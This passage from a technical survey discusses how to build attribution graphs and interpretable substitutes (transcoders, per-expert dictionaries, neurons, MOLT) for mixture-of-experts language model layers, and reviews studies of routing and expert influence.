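A(s→t) = gᵢ* × aₛ × Σ dₛᵀ J eₜ

This is the ordinary edge formula with one extra constant, which rescales the feature's decoder vector. If B's output of 2 comes from a feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, the feature's edge is 0.269 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.538. A's edge is 0.731, and the two edges sum to the full 1.269. Edges into a feature inside the layer don't need this factor, because the feature reads x directly.

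Freezing the routing also helps with designs in which a layer's output at one position would otherwise depend on other positions. Wen and colleagues propose routing that allocates a shared pool of expert slots across all the tokens in a sequence, so the number of experts a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores. With the routing frozen, the layer again processes each position separately.

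Holding weights constant is a common step in attribution. *RelP* (2025), which introduces a circuit-finding method called relevance patching, treats attention weights as constants because the dependence between the weights and what they multiply can prevent contributions from adding up to the output. For example, suppose the output is p × q and both factors are proportional to x. Multiplying the derivative with respect to x by x gives 2pq, twice the actual output. Holding p constant gives pq.

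Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with expert layers, using 120 factual questions. Integrated Gradients moves the input in steps from all-zero embeddings to the real prompt and adds up the gradients along the way. For a smooth model, the resulting contributions should sum to the total change in the output. When the model recomputed its routing at each step, the sum left out a large part of the change. Holding the routing fixed reduced this error substantially. We would expect this if the path crossed routing boundaries, where the output can jump without the change appearing in any gradient.

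A better sum does not make the frozen model describe the real model's behavior away from the prompt any better. Circuit tracing takes its derivatives at the prompt, so it crosses no boundary while building a graph, but researchers may cross one when they test the graph by changing activations.

### When two inputs reach different experts

Comparing two inputs can fail for the same reason. Vicidomini studies how models represent truth, using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In a dense layer with gated neurons, both sentences pass through the same neurons, so the difference between the two outputs splits exactly into a part due to the gates, σ(W_gate x), and a part due to the values they multiply, W_up x. In an expert layer, the two sentences may go to different experts, leaving no common gate whose change we could measure. Vicidomini reports the split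 as undefined in that case and does not construct a substitute.

The layer's total output still adds to the residual stream as before, and Vicidomini confirmed this on two Granite models, which have expert layers, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the totals may be hard to interpret. In one test, a component scored positive if it pushed true and false sentences apart along the model's truth direction, and negative if it worked against that separation. At the layer where the direction was clearest, feed-forward layers in seven dense models scored between −0.41 and −1.43, while the two Granite models scored −0.58 and +0.47. Vicidomini suspects that the two sentences in a pair were routed to different experts, so that the comparison mixed two functions, but did not check how many experts they shared. Only the +0.47 falls outside the dense range, so the evidence for a routing effect comes from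 one model.

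## Replacing an expert layer with interpretable features

Freezing the routing turns an expert layer into a fixed weighted sum of small networks, but each network is still nonlinear. To draw edges through the layer, a researcher needs units that read and write along fixed directions. The researcher can train a single transcoder to imitate the whole layer, train a separate small dictionary (a trained set of features) for each expert, or use the experts' existing neurons, which requires no further training.

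### One transcoder for the whole layer

The simplest approach is to ignore the routing and train a transcoder on the whole layer's input and output, as for a dense layer. Its features then represent the combined effect of the router and the experts, so the graph doesn't include the router and can't show what each expert did. A single set of features also has to approximate a function whose output can jump when the router selects different experts.

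Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a more basic objection about size. It rests on what they call neuron features, the transcoder features that nearly copy one neuron of the original layer. They count a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder vector is close to the direction that a neuron reads and its decoder vector is close to the direction that the same neuron writes. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. The threshold isn't arbitrary, because in most of their transcoders these features form a visibly separate cluster. They count a gated neuron as two units, because its activation can be positive or negative and it writes in opposite directions in the two cases.

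In dense models, the neuron features seem to account for most of a transcoder's faithfulness to the layer it replaces. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's Jacobian. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Widening the transcoder didn't help much. Of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared when the transcoder was retrained from a different random start, which is close to the 20,480 units that the layer's 10,240 neurons provide.

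The comparison is worse for the transcoder in an expert layer because the layer has so many neurons. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 per layer, and a typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features. Counting each neuron twice gives 263,168 units, slightly more than the transcoder has features. A perfectly trained transcoder could therefore give nearly every neuron its two features and have none left for anything else. Training it would then take a lot of computation to recover what was already in the published weights.

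Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 26 of that model. They trained two transcoders that keep the 32 strongest features on each token. One started from random weights and the other with its encoder vectors set to the neurons' reading directions plus a little noise. In the first, 15.8% of the features were neuron features, and they covered 25.6% of the layer's neurons. In the second, 30.7% of the features were neuron features, and they covered 44.0% of the neurons. If the transcoders had the typical width, the first had about 41,400 neuron features, which together matched about 33,700 neurons.

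Neither transcoder came close to copying the layer, even with the better starting point, and most features in both matched no neuron. Some of the unmatched features may still be useful because they represent real combinations of neurons. A match rate based on weights can't show whether they do, though, and in dense models the unmatched features were the unstable ones.

In a separate test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated networks to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A network of the same design and width as the original reproduced only 72.6% of its neurons, one half as wide reproduced 28.2%, and one a quarter as wide reproduced 6.3%. The output error grew much more gradually as width decreased, so a narrower network can predict a layer's output well while computing it differently. The Qwen transcoders may have the same problem, which would make the missing neurons less surprising.

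With the random start, the transcoder was more likely to miss neuron features that fired rarely. Firing frequency predicted which features it included, with a score of 0.79 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neurons in a seldom-selected expert can fire only when that expert runs, so we expect a whole-layer transcoder to miss more of the neurons in the most specialised experts. The appendix doesn't break the results down by expert, so we can't confirm this.

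They advise avoiding transcoders with an expansion factor below 4, which they say "practically means not using transcoders at all" for expert models. If the factor counts features per neuron, as their argument implies, Qwen's layer would need about 526,000 features, or 21 million across the model's 40 layers. That is expensive, but Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. The advice applies most to researchers with ordinary budgets, and it is based on one layer of one expert model.

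### One dictionary per expert

A whole-layer transcoder has to infer from the residual stream which experts to imitate, although the router has already computed this. Bistras and Johnson use the router's answer directly. In layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, they give each of the 128 routed experts its own bank of 512 features. When the router selects expert 76, bank 76 opens, and the banks of unselected experts stay closed. For a selected expert i, the transcoder version predicts the expert's output as

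ŷᵢ = Dᵢ TopK₄(ReLU(Eᵢ x + bᵢ))

where TopK₄ keeps the four largest values and sets the rest to zero. (The formula leaves out a step that centres the data.) Eight experts run on each token, so eight banks open, which gives 4,096 candidate features out of 65,536 and at most 32 active ones. Training minimises the squared error of the weighted outputs, gᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ), where yᵢ is the expert's true output. They also trained an autoencoder version, which reads yᵢ itself in place of x and only has to reconstruct it.

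In this design, each feature belongs to a known expert, so the edge formula for frozen routing applies directly. Gemma 4 also normalises the summed output of the routed experts, so a graph would have to freeze the normalisation denominator too.

A bank for each expert might do better for uninteresting reasons, such as having more features in total or fewer to choose from on each token. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three controls, all with the same limit of 32 active features:

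- The wide rank bank has eight banks of 8,192 features. The router's highest-scoring expert always uses the first bank, the second-highest the second, and so on. It stores as many features as the main design but has 16 times as many candidates on each token.
- The narrow rank bank works the same way with only 512 features in each bank. It matches the main design's candidates per token but stores far fewer features.
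- The shuffled design keeps 128 banks of 512 but reassigns them to experts at random for every text sequence, so no bank can specialise in one expert.

The table gives each design's explained variance, the share of variation in the weighted expert outputs that it reproduced. The figures are averages over three training runs of ten million tokens.

| Design | Features stored | Candidates per token | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
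|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.432 | 0.518 |
| Wide rank bank | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.347 | 0.481 |
| Narrow rank bank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.371 | 0.458 |
| Shuffled banks | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.118 | 0.387 |

The bank for each expert did best in every comparison, and its worst run beat the best run of every control. The shuffled transcoder's 0.118 is less informative than it seems, because all eight open banks receive the same x and nothing in that input indicates which expert's output a shuffled bank should predict. The rank banks are more useful controls. The narrow one beat the wide one as a transcoder despite having a sixteenth of the features, which suggests that the wide one needed longer training. Bistras and Johnson allow that the wide one might improve with its own tuning or a longer run.

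Part of the advantage also comes from the smaller space that a bank serving one expert has to cover. Each expert in this model has 704 neurons, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions within the 2,816-dimensional residual stream. A rank bank must cover the subspaces of many experts. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the gain this explains.

The study leaves open most of what matters for circuit tracing. As noted, Bistras and Johnson did not test what the features mean or how well the model predicts with the substitute in place. They also did not suppress a feature to see whether the effects match, or check whether different banks learn the same feature, which could fill a graph with duplicates. All the results come from one layer, and they consulted the evaluation text while developing the method. They reused runs from that development work for the main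 design, so they knew those results before they trained the controls.

The study also doesn't compare this design with a single transcoder for the whole layer, so it doesn't show which approach is better. Its score measures each expert's output separately, and errors in eight outputs may partly cancel or add up in the sum. Still, a transcoder that misses 57% of the variance would put much of a graph into error nodes. The shared expert also needs its own replacement, because the banks cover only the routed experts. Training this design took 10% to 16% longer than training the wide rank bank.

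### The experts' own neurons

If we know which experts ran, we can also split their outputs into contributions from individual neurons. Expert i's output is a sum over its neurons, yᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼ wⱼ, where hⱼ is neuron j's activation and wⱼ is its column of the output matrix. In a graph where expert i's routing weight is frozen at gᵢ*, each neuron contributes gᵢ* hⱼ wⱼ. Keeping all these terms leaves no reconstruction error, and keeping only the largest gives a sparse approximation.

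Bistras and Johnson suggest keeping the four largest terms from each selected expert and comparing the result with their banks, but they haven't run this test. The comparison would be somewhat uneven, because each expert has 704 neurons to choose from and a bank has 512 features. The neurons can also have negative activations, and computing them requires running the expert that a transcoder is supposed to replace. Having to run the expert hardly matters for circuit tracing, since the researcher has to run the original model on the prompt anyway.

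Neurons don't depend on a random starting point, so two groups that study the same model will get the same units. But people may find neurons harder to interpret. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that autoencoder features do much better than neurons on automated interpretability, in which a language model tries to explain what each unit responds to. This remained true when the test used only the most active neurons in a layer.

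Shabalin and Piotrowski's own test was more mixed. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but the neuron did noticeably worse when they sampled examples from its whole range. They recommend keeping roughly the 64 strongest neurons on each token, which avoids most of the ambiguous weak activations. The large number of neurons in an expert model may also help. They looked for neurons whose strongest activation fell on a specific two-word phrase, and found one for 20.1% of the phrases they tested in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, compared with almost none in dense models. They have also built attribution graphs from expert neurons, which no one appears to have done with per-expert dictionaries.

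### Substitutes with gates of their own

All the units so far write along one fixed direction. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that this describes some computations inefficiently. For example, Anthropic's transcoders broke addition into a lookup table of very specific features, such as one for 6 + 9 giving a final digit of 5. If the model adds with a simple geometric operation on numbers, as other work suggests, a lookup table would need a huge number of features to describe a fairly compact computation.

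Their substitute, called MOLT for short, replaces features with whole linear maps:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × Uₜ Vₜ x

The term φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) is a gate, which is zero for most transforms on any given token. When the gate is open, the transform multiplies x by the matrix Uₜ Vₜ and adds the result to the output. This closely resembles an expert layer, with the gate corresponding to the routing weight and a linear map replacing the expert's nonlinear network. However, each gate opens according to its own threshold, regardless of the other gates, whereas a router compares the experts and selects a fixed number of them.

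Learning many full matrices would take too many parameters. For a residual stream of width 2,816, like Gemma's, each would have about 7.9 million entries. MOLT instead builds each transform from two smaller matrices, V and U. V reduces x to a few values, whose number is the transform's rank, and U expands them again. A transform of rank 32 needs about 180,000 parameters. The best mix that Lindsey and colleagues found had 16 transforms of rank 32 for every one of rank 512, along with transforms of intermediate rank.

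Mixture of Decoders, which another group developed at about the same time, solves the problem differently. As Lindsey and colleagues describe it, the transforms keep their full rank but share parameters. Each column of Uₜ is the entry-by-entry product of two vectors, one specific to that column and shared by all transforms, the other specific to transform t and shared by all columns. Adding a transform therefore requires only one new vector for U. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their low-rank version tends to produce narrower and more readable transforms, but they haven't compared the two.

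On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLT had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLT beat transcoders that had used 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer research model, MOLT's Jacobian was also closer than the transcoders' to the real layer's. This is because each active transcoder feature adds only one input direction and one output direction to the Jacobian, so with 32 active features its rank is at most 32. A few transforms can reach a much higher rank. The same argument should apply to an expert layer, whose frozen Jacobian is a weighted sum of the Jacobians of several networks, each with hundreds of neurons. However, Lindsey and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they didn't specifically test an expert layer.

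A transform has no output direction of its own, so it can't serve as an ordinary node in a graph. Instead, the nodes come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the layer, and the transforms label the edges between them. If we freeze the gates, the formula gives the part of an edge from feature s to feature j that passes through transform t:

aₛ × φₜ* × eⱼᵀ Uₜ Vₜ dₛ

Here φₜ* is the gate's value on the prompt. As with a frozen attention pattern, the graph can't show why the gate was open. Lindsey and colleagues found some transforms that performed recognisable computations, but others were less helpful. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform that was itself about France, which adds little to what the two features already show.

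MOLT and the per-expert banks could be combined by giving each native expert a few linear transforms and gating them with the model's own router. The gates would then match the model's routing by construction. Neither group has tried this.

### Cross-layer decoders and later routing

All these designs imitate one layer at a time. On dense models, Ameisen and colleagues got better graphs from cross-layer transcoders. Judging from the two sets of equations, that advantage is unlikely to carry over in full to expert models.

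A feature at layer k adds its activation a(k) times a decoder vector d(k→ℓ) to the reconstructed output of a later layer ℓ. The decoder vector is fixed, so the contribution has the same direction whatever happens between the two layers. In an expert model, the real output of layer ℓ depends on which experts its router selects, and that selection can depend on information that attention and other layers added after layer k. The decoder vector can therefore at best represent an average over the experts that tend to run when the feature is active.

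In the invented layer with experts A, B and C, the output along the direction that the later feature reads was 1.269 when A and B ran and 0.163 when A and C ran. Suppose an earlier feature is active equally often in both situations, always with the same strength. Its best fixed contribution is the average, 0.716, which is wrong by 0.553 every time. Features at layer ℓ itself could correct the error, because they read the same stream as the router. But then the graph needs extra features at layer ℓ, which cross-layer decoders were meant to avoid.

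*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that later expert selections depend on earlier changes. Xu and colleagues replaced selected experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and used derivatives to predict how the model's preference between two answers would change. On Qwen, the average error was 0.055 logits. When they forced later layers to keep their original experts, it fell to 0.0002, so most of the error came from later layers switching experts. They did not study transcoders, but a fixed decoder vector cannot represent such a switch.

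One fix would be to give each feature a separate decoder vector for every expert in its own layer and every later one, and let each layer's router select which vectors are active. But a feature in the first of Gemma 4 26B-A4B's 30 layers would then need 30 × 128 = 3,840 vectors for the routed experts alone, or about 10.8 million parameters.

Cross-layer transcoders also face criticism on dense models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network whose true circuit is known and finds that a cross-layer transcoder can produce the right outputs while wrongly representing a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps.

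For example, suppose a model must output "yes" only when a differs from b and c differs from d, where each is either +1 or −1. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer checks that both pairs differ. Only four combinations of inputs give "yes". A cross-layer transcoder can learn one first-layer feature for each of the four and have it write the final answer directly into the second layer's output, so the graph would show no second step.

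The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so adding a second vector as long as the first multiplies that length by only √2, or about 1.41. Activating a separate feature in the later layer would add a full second penalty. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty whenever it reconstructs the output equally well.

It is less clear how often this happens in real language models. The critics call their own evidence from these models preliminary, and they have no known true circuit to check it against. Two other studies also suggest that it happens. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, a dense model, with a budget of 360 active features per token that training could distribute freely over the 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 of them, layer 16 received 14.4,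 and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the last layers' small share partly to earlier features that write to those layers. Their explanation may sometimes be correct, since models do amplify the same information over several layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation. This interpretation assumes that neurons are the right standard for comparison, an assumption that the critics' toy example doesn't require.

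Substitutes that cover one layer at a time therefore seem safer for an expert model, but they give longer paths through the graph and, as on dense models, a lower replacement score.

### What residual-stream autoencoders add

Qwen's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the largest public collection of features for expert models, contains no substitutes for expert layers. It provides sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, two of which, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, have expert layers. For each layer of these two, it offers one autoencoder with about 32,000 features, of which 50 are active on each token, and one with about 128,000, of which 100 are active. All of the autoencoders describe the residual stream after a layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares public collections and lists transcoders for the Gemma and Llama collections but only residual-stream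 autoencoders for Qwen-Scope.

These autoencoders are practical for unusual architectures because they need only the vector that results from a layer, whether attention, a recurrent layer or a set of experts produced it. They also let a researcher change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. In one of Qwen's examples, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing one Chinese-language feature stopped the model from using Chinese.

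Residual-stream autoencoders don't show the computation between one state and the next. Suppose a feature for Texas is active after layer 20 but not before it. The autoencoder alone can't show whether attention or an expert wrote it. We can narrow this down with the model's weights, because attention and the experts add their outputs to the residual stream. The dot product of each expert's weighted output with the feature's encoder vector is that expert's direct contribution to the feature's input. A hypothetical input of 3.0 might split into 0.4 from attention, 0.6 from the shared expert and 2.0 from one routed expert.

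This identifies the expert that wrote the feature but not what in the expert's input caused it to do so. Finding the cause requires tracing a path through the expert's nonlinear network, using neurons, transcoders or linear transforms. Qwen-Scope covers every layer, so it could provide the nodes for a MOLT-style graph, but someone would still have to train the transforms that connect them.

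## Attribution graphs built on open expert models

The only attribution graphs published for models with expert layers use the experts' own neurons as nodes. These graphs need a rule for passing attribution through a gated neuron, whose activation is nonlinear because it multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski use relevance patching (RelP), in a form that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) developed for individual neurons in a dense model.

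### How attribution passes through a raw neuron

RelP changes only the model's backward pass, which computes the derivatives. At each nonlinear operation, it holds part of the calculation fixed at its value from the forward pass, so that the rest is linear.

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP does on the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The vector divided by a measure of its size | Holds the divisor constant |
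| Attention | A sum over earlier positions, weighted by the attention pattern | Holds the pattern constant |
| Activation function (SiLU) | z × sigmoid(z) | Holds sigmoid(z) constant |
| Gated product | SiLU(p) × q | Halves the derivative for each factor |

The normalisation and attention rules are the same ones transcoder graphs use. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input z by a sigmoid factor between 0 and 1. The ordinary derivative is the slope of the SiLU curve at z. RelP instead uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point on the curve, so multiplying by z gives exactly the model's SiLU output.

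The halving rule prevents double counting when both factors of a product depend on the input. If p = 2 and q = 3, SiLU(p) is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762 and the activation is 1.762 × 3 = 5.29. The rule gives p and q credit for 2.64 each, whereas without it each would get credit for the full 5.29. The equal split is a convention that gives whatever opened the neuron's gate as much credit as whatever supplied the value.

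A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the quantity being explained, usually the sum of the top few logits. The edge from one neuron to another is the first neuron's activation multiplied by the derivative of the second's. Arora and colleagues block paths through the intervening feed-forward layers so that each edge measures only the direct effect. They then divide each edge by the target's activation and multiply it by the target's score. If a source supplies 1.0 of a target's activation of 4.0, and the target's score is 1.2, the edge accounts for (1.0 / 4.0) × 1.2 = 0.3 of the output.

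*RelP* compares these scores with activation patching, which replaces an activation in the running model and measures the effect. On eight dense models from four families, RelP's scores matched the measured effects more closely than ordinary gradient scores did, especially for feed-forward outputs.

### What neuron circuits explain in dense models

Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder versions put a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons and 40 others to evaluate the resulting circuits.

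Arora and colleagues measured the circuits' faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how much of the preference remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average value, and the ideal is 1. Completeness is how much remains when the circuit's own neurons are set to their average values, and the ideal is 0. The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different measure, for which higher is better. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. Arora and colleagues summarise the result by saying that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token position.

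Two choices made the circuits this small. First, Arora and colleagues treated the activations before a feed-forward layer's output matrix as its neurons, while earlier comparisons had often used the components of its output vector. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features and needed one backward pass instead of the ten used by their version of Integrated Gradients.

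The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A graph that size is too large to read, so a person still has to select and group the nodes.

The researchers traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The automatic procedure returned 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups much like the ones in Haiku, including groups for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's answer as expected for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. The similarity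 to the Haiku result is reassuring because the methods and models differed, although the researchers knew that result when they chose the 23 neurons.

A different family of models also supports the agreement result. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP to propose neurons in a dense one-billion-parameter Pythia model, then tested them by changing their activations. By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main route by which the subject's number reached the verb. The same circuit worked on sentences from Wikipedia. However, agreement is a simple and very common grammatical task, and a circuit for a rarer skill could be much larger.

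### Inspecting two Qwen models by hand

The rules in the table do not cover routers, because Llama has none. The obvious extension is to hold each expert's routing weight constant, as in the frozen layer described earlier. In the appendix presenting their expert graphs, Shabalin and Piotrowski do not say whether they did this.

They began with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that runs 10 of its 512 routed experts on each token. They used the base versions, which were not trained as assistants. They compared these models' graphs with neuron and transcoder graphs of the dense Gemma 3 4B on the same prompt.

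In many layers, one routed expert dominated the graph, and its neurons seemed to share a theme, judging from the texts that activated them most. The shared expert's neurons were also important, but most of them were polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that an expert model may represent a concept as a combination of a few neurons from a single expert. If so, the right unit for a graph would be a small group of neurons within one expert.

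This is suggestive at best. The observations come from reading a handful of graphs, and the appendix doesn't list the themes, experts or prompts, or explain how the graphs treat Qwen3.5's recurrent layers. People who look for a common theme in a few dozen neurons will often find one, so a stronger test would be whether readers can tell the dominant expert's neurons from a random selection.

### Measuring concentration on Gemma 4

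Shabalin and Piotrowski then measured the uneven spread in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They built graphs for 23 short prompts covering code, non-English text, factual recall, arithmetic and sequence continuation. For each graph, they summed the influence of all nodes belonging to the same expert in the same layer.

Their measure of concentration is the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. With n shares sorted from smallest to largest,

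G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

For four experts with 0%, 0%, 20% and 80% of a layer's influence, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so G = (0.2 + 2.4) / 4 = 0.65. If two of the experts had 50% each, G would still be 0.5, because the other two would have none. In general, G = 1 − m/n when m of n members share the influence equally and the rest have none.

An expert layer therefore scores well above 0 even when the experts that run contribute equally. As a baseline, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the index with each node's influence divided equally among the eight routed experts active on its token. This gave an average of 0.62, compared with 0.92 in the actual graphs. If the index covers all 128 routed experts, 0.62 corresponds to an equal split among about 49 of them and 0.92 to a split among about 10.

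The comparison itself creates part of the gap. A neuron belongs to one expert, so a layer with a single routed node in the graph always looks concentrated, while the comparison spreads that node's influence over eight experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore repeated the calculation using only layers with at least 20 routed nodes in every graph. The actual graphs scored 0.88 and the even spread 0.55, so the gap did not shrink. A stricter comparison would assign each node at random to one of the eight experts instead of dividing its influence among them.

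The appendix doesn't make clear whether the index includes the shared expert. If it does, that expert's large share could account for much of the 0.92. Another result avoids this problem by covering only the routed experts. The two most influential routed experts in a layer together held more than half of the routed influence, whereas an equal split among eight would give any two 25%. The concentration therefore looks real, although some of it may come from the router giving its top-ranked expert a larger weight.

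### Why routed experts have so little influence

In most layers of these graphs, the shared expert has more influence than all the routed experts together, though it supplies only 27% of the neurons that run on a token. Even in a layer where the shared and routed experts had equal influence, the average shared neuron would have 2.7 times as much as the average routed neuron that runs. In the model's last five layers (25 to 29), pruning removes every routed neuron from the graph.

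Shabalin and Piotrowski offer two explanations. The way attribution graphs are formulated may be flawed, or the routed experts may matter less in some layers.

A graph could undercount routed experts in several ways, the simplest of which is pruning. If 1,000 routed neurons each add 0.002 to a logit, they add 2 in total, but a threshold of 0.005 would remove them all. Routed influence is more vulnerable to pruning than shared influence because it is spread over more than twice as many neurons. A graph could also undercount routed experts if the software applied the halving rule to the product of routing weight and neuron activation. Half of each routed neuron's credit would then go to the router, while the shared expert would keep all of its credit.

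Frozen routing is a less likely cause. A frozen graph misses any effect that an expert has by changing which experts run later. But when Xu and colleagues fixed which experts ran in later layers during their replacement experiments, the average effect on the answer scores was 91.2% as large as with free routing on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 92.8% as large on Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Most of an expert's effect therefore seems to reach the answer without changing which experts run later. They changed experts only at the last position of the prompt, and they did not compare routed experts with the shared one.

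It is also plausible that routed experts matter less, since the prompts were short and continuing a simple sequence may need little from specialised experts. This is harder to accept for the last five layers, because training would have to leave nearly three-quarters of the neurons that run there contributing almost nothing. Those neurons may matter on other kinds of text. Pruning seems the more likely reason that routed experts disappear completely in those layers, but no one has reported a test.

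The decisive test would be to remove each part from the model. For every layer, a researcher could replace the summed output of the routed experts with its average over many texts, measure how much the logits in the graph change, and then do the same for the shared expert. If replacing the routed output in layers 25 to 29 barely changes the logits on these 23 prompts, the graphs are right about those layers. If it changes them about as much as replacing the shared expert's output does, the graphs are missing something. Adding up the routed neurons' scores before pruning would then show where their contribution is lost. A large total would point to pruning, and a small one to the rules for passing attribution backwards.

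Shabalin and Piotrowski report no such interventions on the expert graphs. They also give no replacement scores for these graphs, so we don't know how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

### Earlier work on factual recall

Researchers had assigned credit to individual experts before anyone drew a graph of one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how three expert models complete factual statements such as the capital of a country. Their score for an expert neuron is

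I(v) = log p(w | u + g v) − log p(w | u)

where w is the correct next word, u is the residual stream entering the expert layer, v is what the neuron writes and g is its expert's routing weight. The probability p comes from decoding the stream at that depth, as if the model had no later layers.

The score therefore measures only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. In the Dallas example, a neuron that writes "Texas" would score low for "Austin", even if a later layer used "Texas" to produce "Austin". An attribution graph would show both steps, with an edge from this neuron to one in the later layer. The scores also don't add up to the model's output, because the logarithm of a probability is not a linear function of the residual stream.

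Li and colleagues report that expert models gain more from each feed-forward layer than dense models. For Qwen1.5-MoE and its dense counterpart, they give gains per layer of 0.294 and 0.213 in the text but 0.307 and 0.203 in a table. In both versions, most of the advantage comes from dividing by the number of layers, because the expert model has 24 and the dense one has 32. The total gains in the table are 7.36 and 6.49. Mixtral and the dense Mistral-7B have almost identical gains per layer, at 0.212 and 0.211.

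Their ablations are more informative, because removing experts changes what the model does. They ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts and counted how often the correct word was among its ten most likely predictions.

| Experts running | Correct word in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Shared expert and second-highest routed expert | 4% |
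| Shared expert and highest-scoring routed expert | 82% |
| Shared expert and top four routed experts (normal) | 85% |

This is further evidence, this time from an intervention, that one routed expert accounts for most of the routed experts' contribution. It also shows that neither shared nor routed experts can recall facts alone, which counts against a general claim that routed experts hardly matter. However, the restriction disturbs the whole model at once, so the drop to 3% doesn't show how much any single layer contributes. Qwen1.5-MoE is also much older than Gemma 4 and divides its capacity differently between shared and routed experts.

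*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, followed the score through training. It compared checkpoints of OLMoE-1B-7B, which has expert layers, with those of the dense OLMo-7B on 906 factual and linguistic completions. Between one checkpoint and the next, the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose importance rose most accounted for 48.9% of all gains in importance in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo. But disabling the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons reduced success by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in OLMo.

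Wang and colleagues conclude that expert models store knowledge in a more distributed way. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the model whose gains were more concentrated lost less when its top neurons were disabled. Other neurons may compensate for the disabled ones, or the score may not reliably reflect what a neuron does in the full model. The two models also had different training data, and OLMoE trained for twice as many steps, so we can't attribute the difference to the experts alone.

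### Since the Gemma 4 graphs

Searches of arXiv found no later attribution graph of an expert model. Newer studies have examined these models in other ways. For example, Xu and colleagues studied expert replacements, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) analyses domain specialisation at the neuron level.

Some of the tools needed for larger graphs already exist. *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues' follow-up to their work on neuron circuits, presents a pipeline that clusters a graph's nodes and automatically writes a description of each cluster. The pipeline accepts graphs from any tracing algorithm, so researchers could in principle use it to test whether a dominant expert's neurons form their own cluster. Shabalin and Piotrowski judged this only by eye.

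## Explaining why a token is sent to an expert

An attribution graph with frozen routing does not explain why the router chose the experts that ran. That choice should be easier to trace than an expert's computation, because router scores are linear in the normalised residual stream. Each score is a sum of contributions from everything written to the stream earlier.

### The routing margin as a node in the graph

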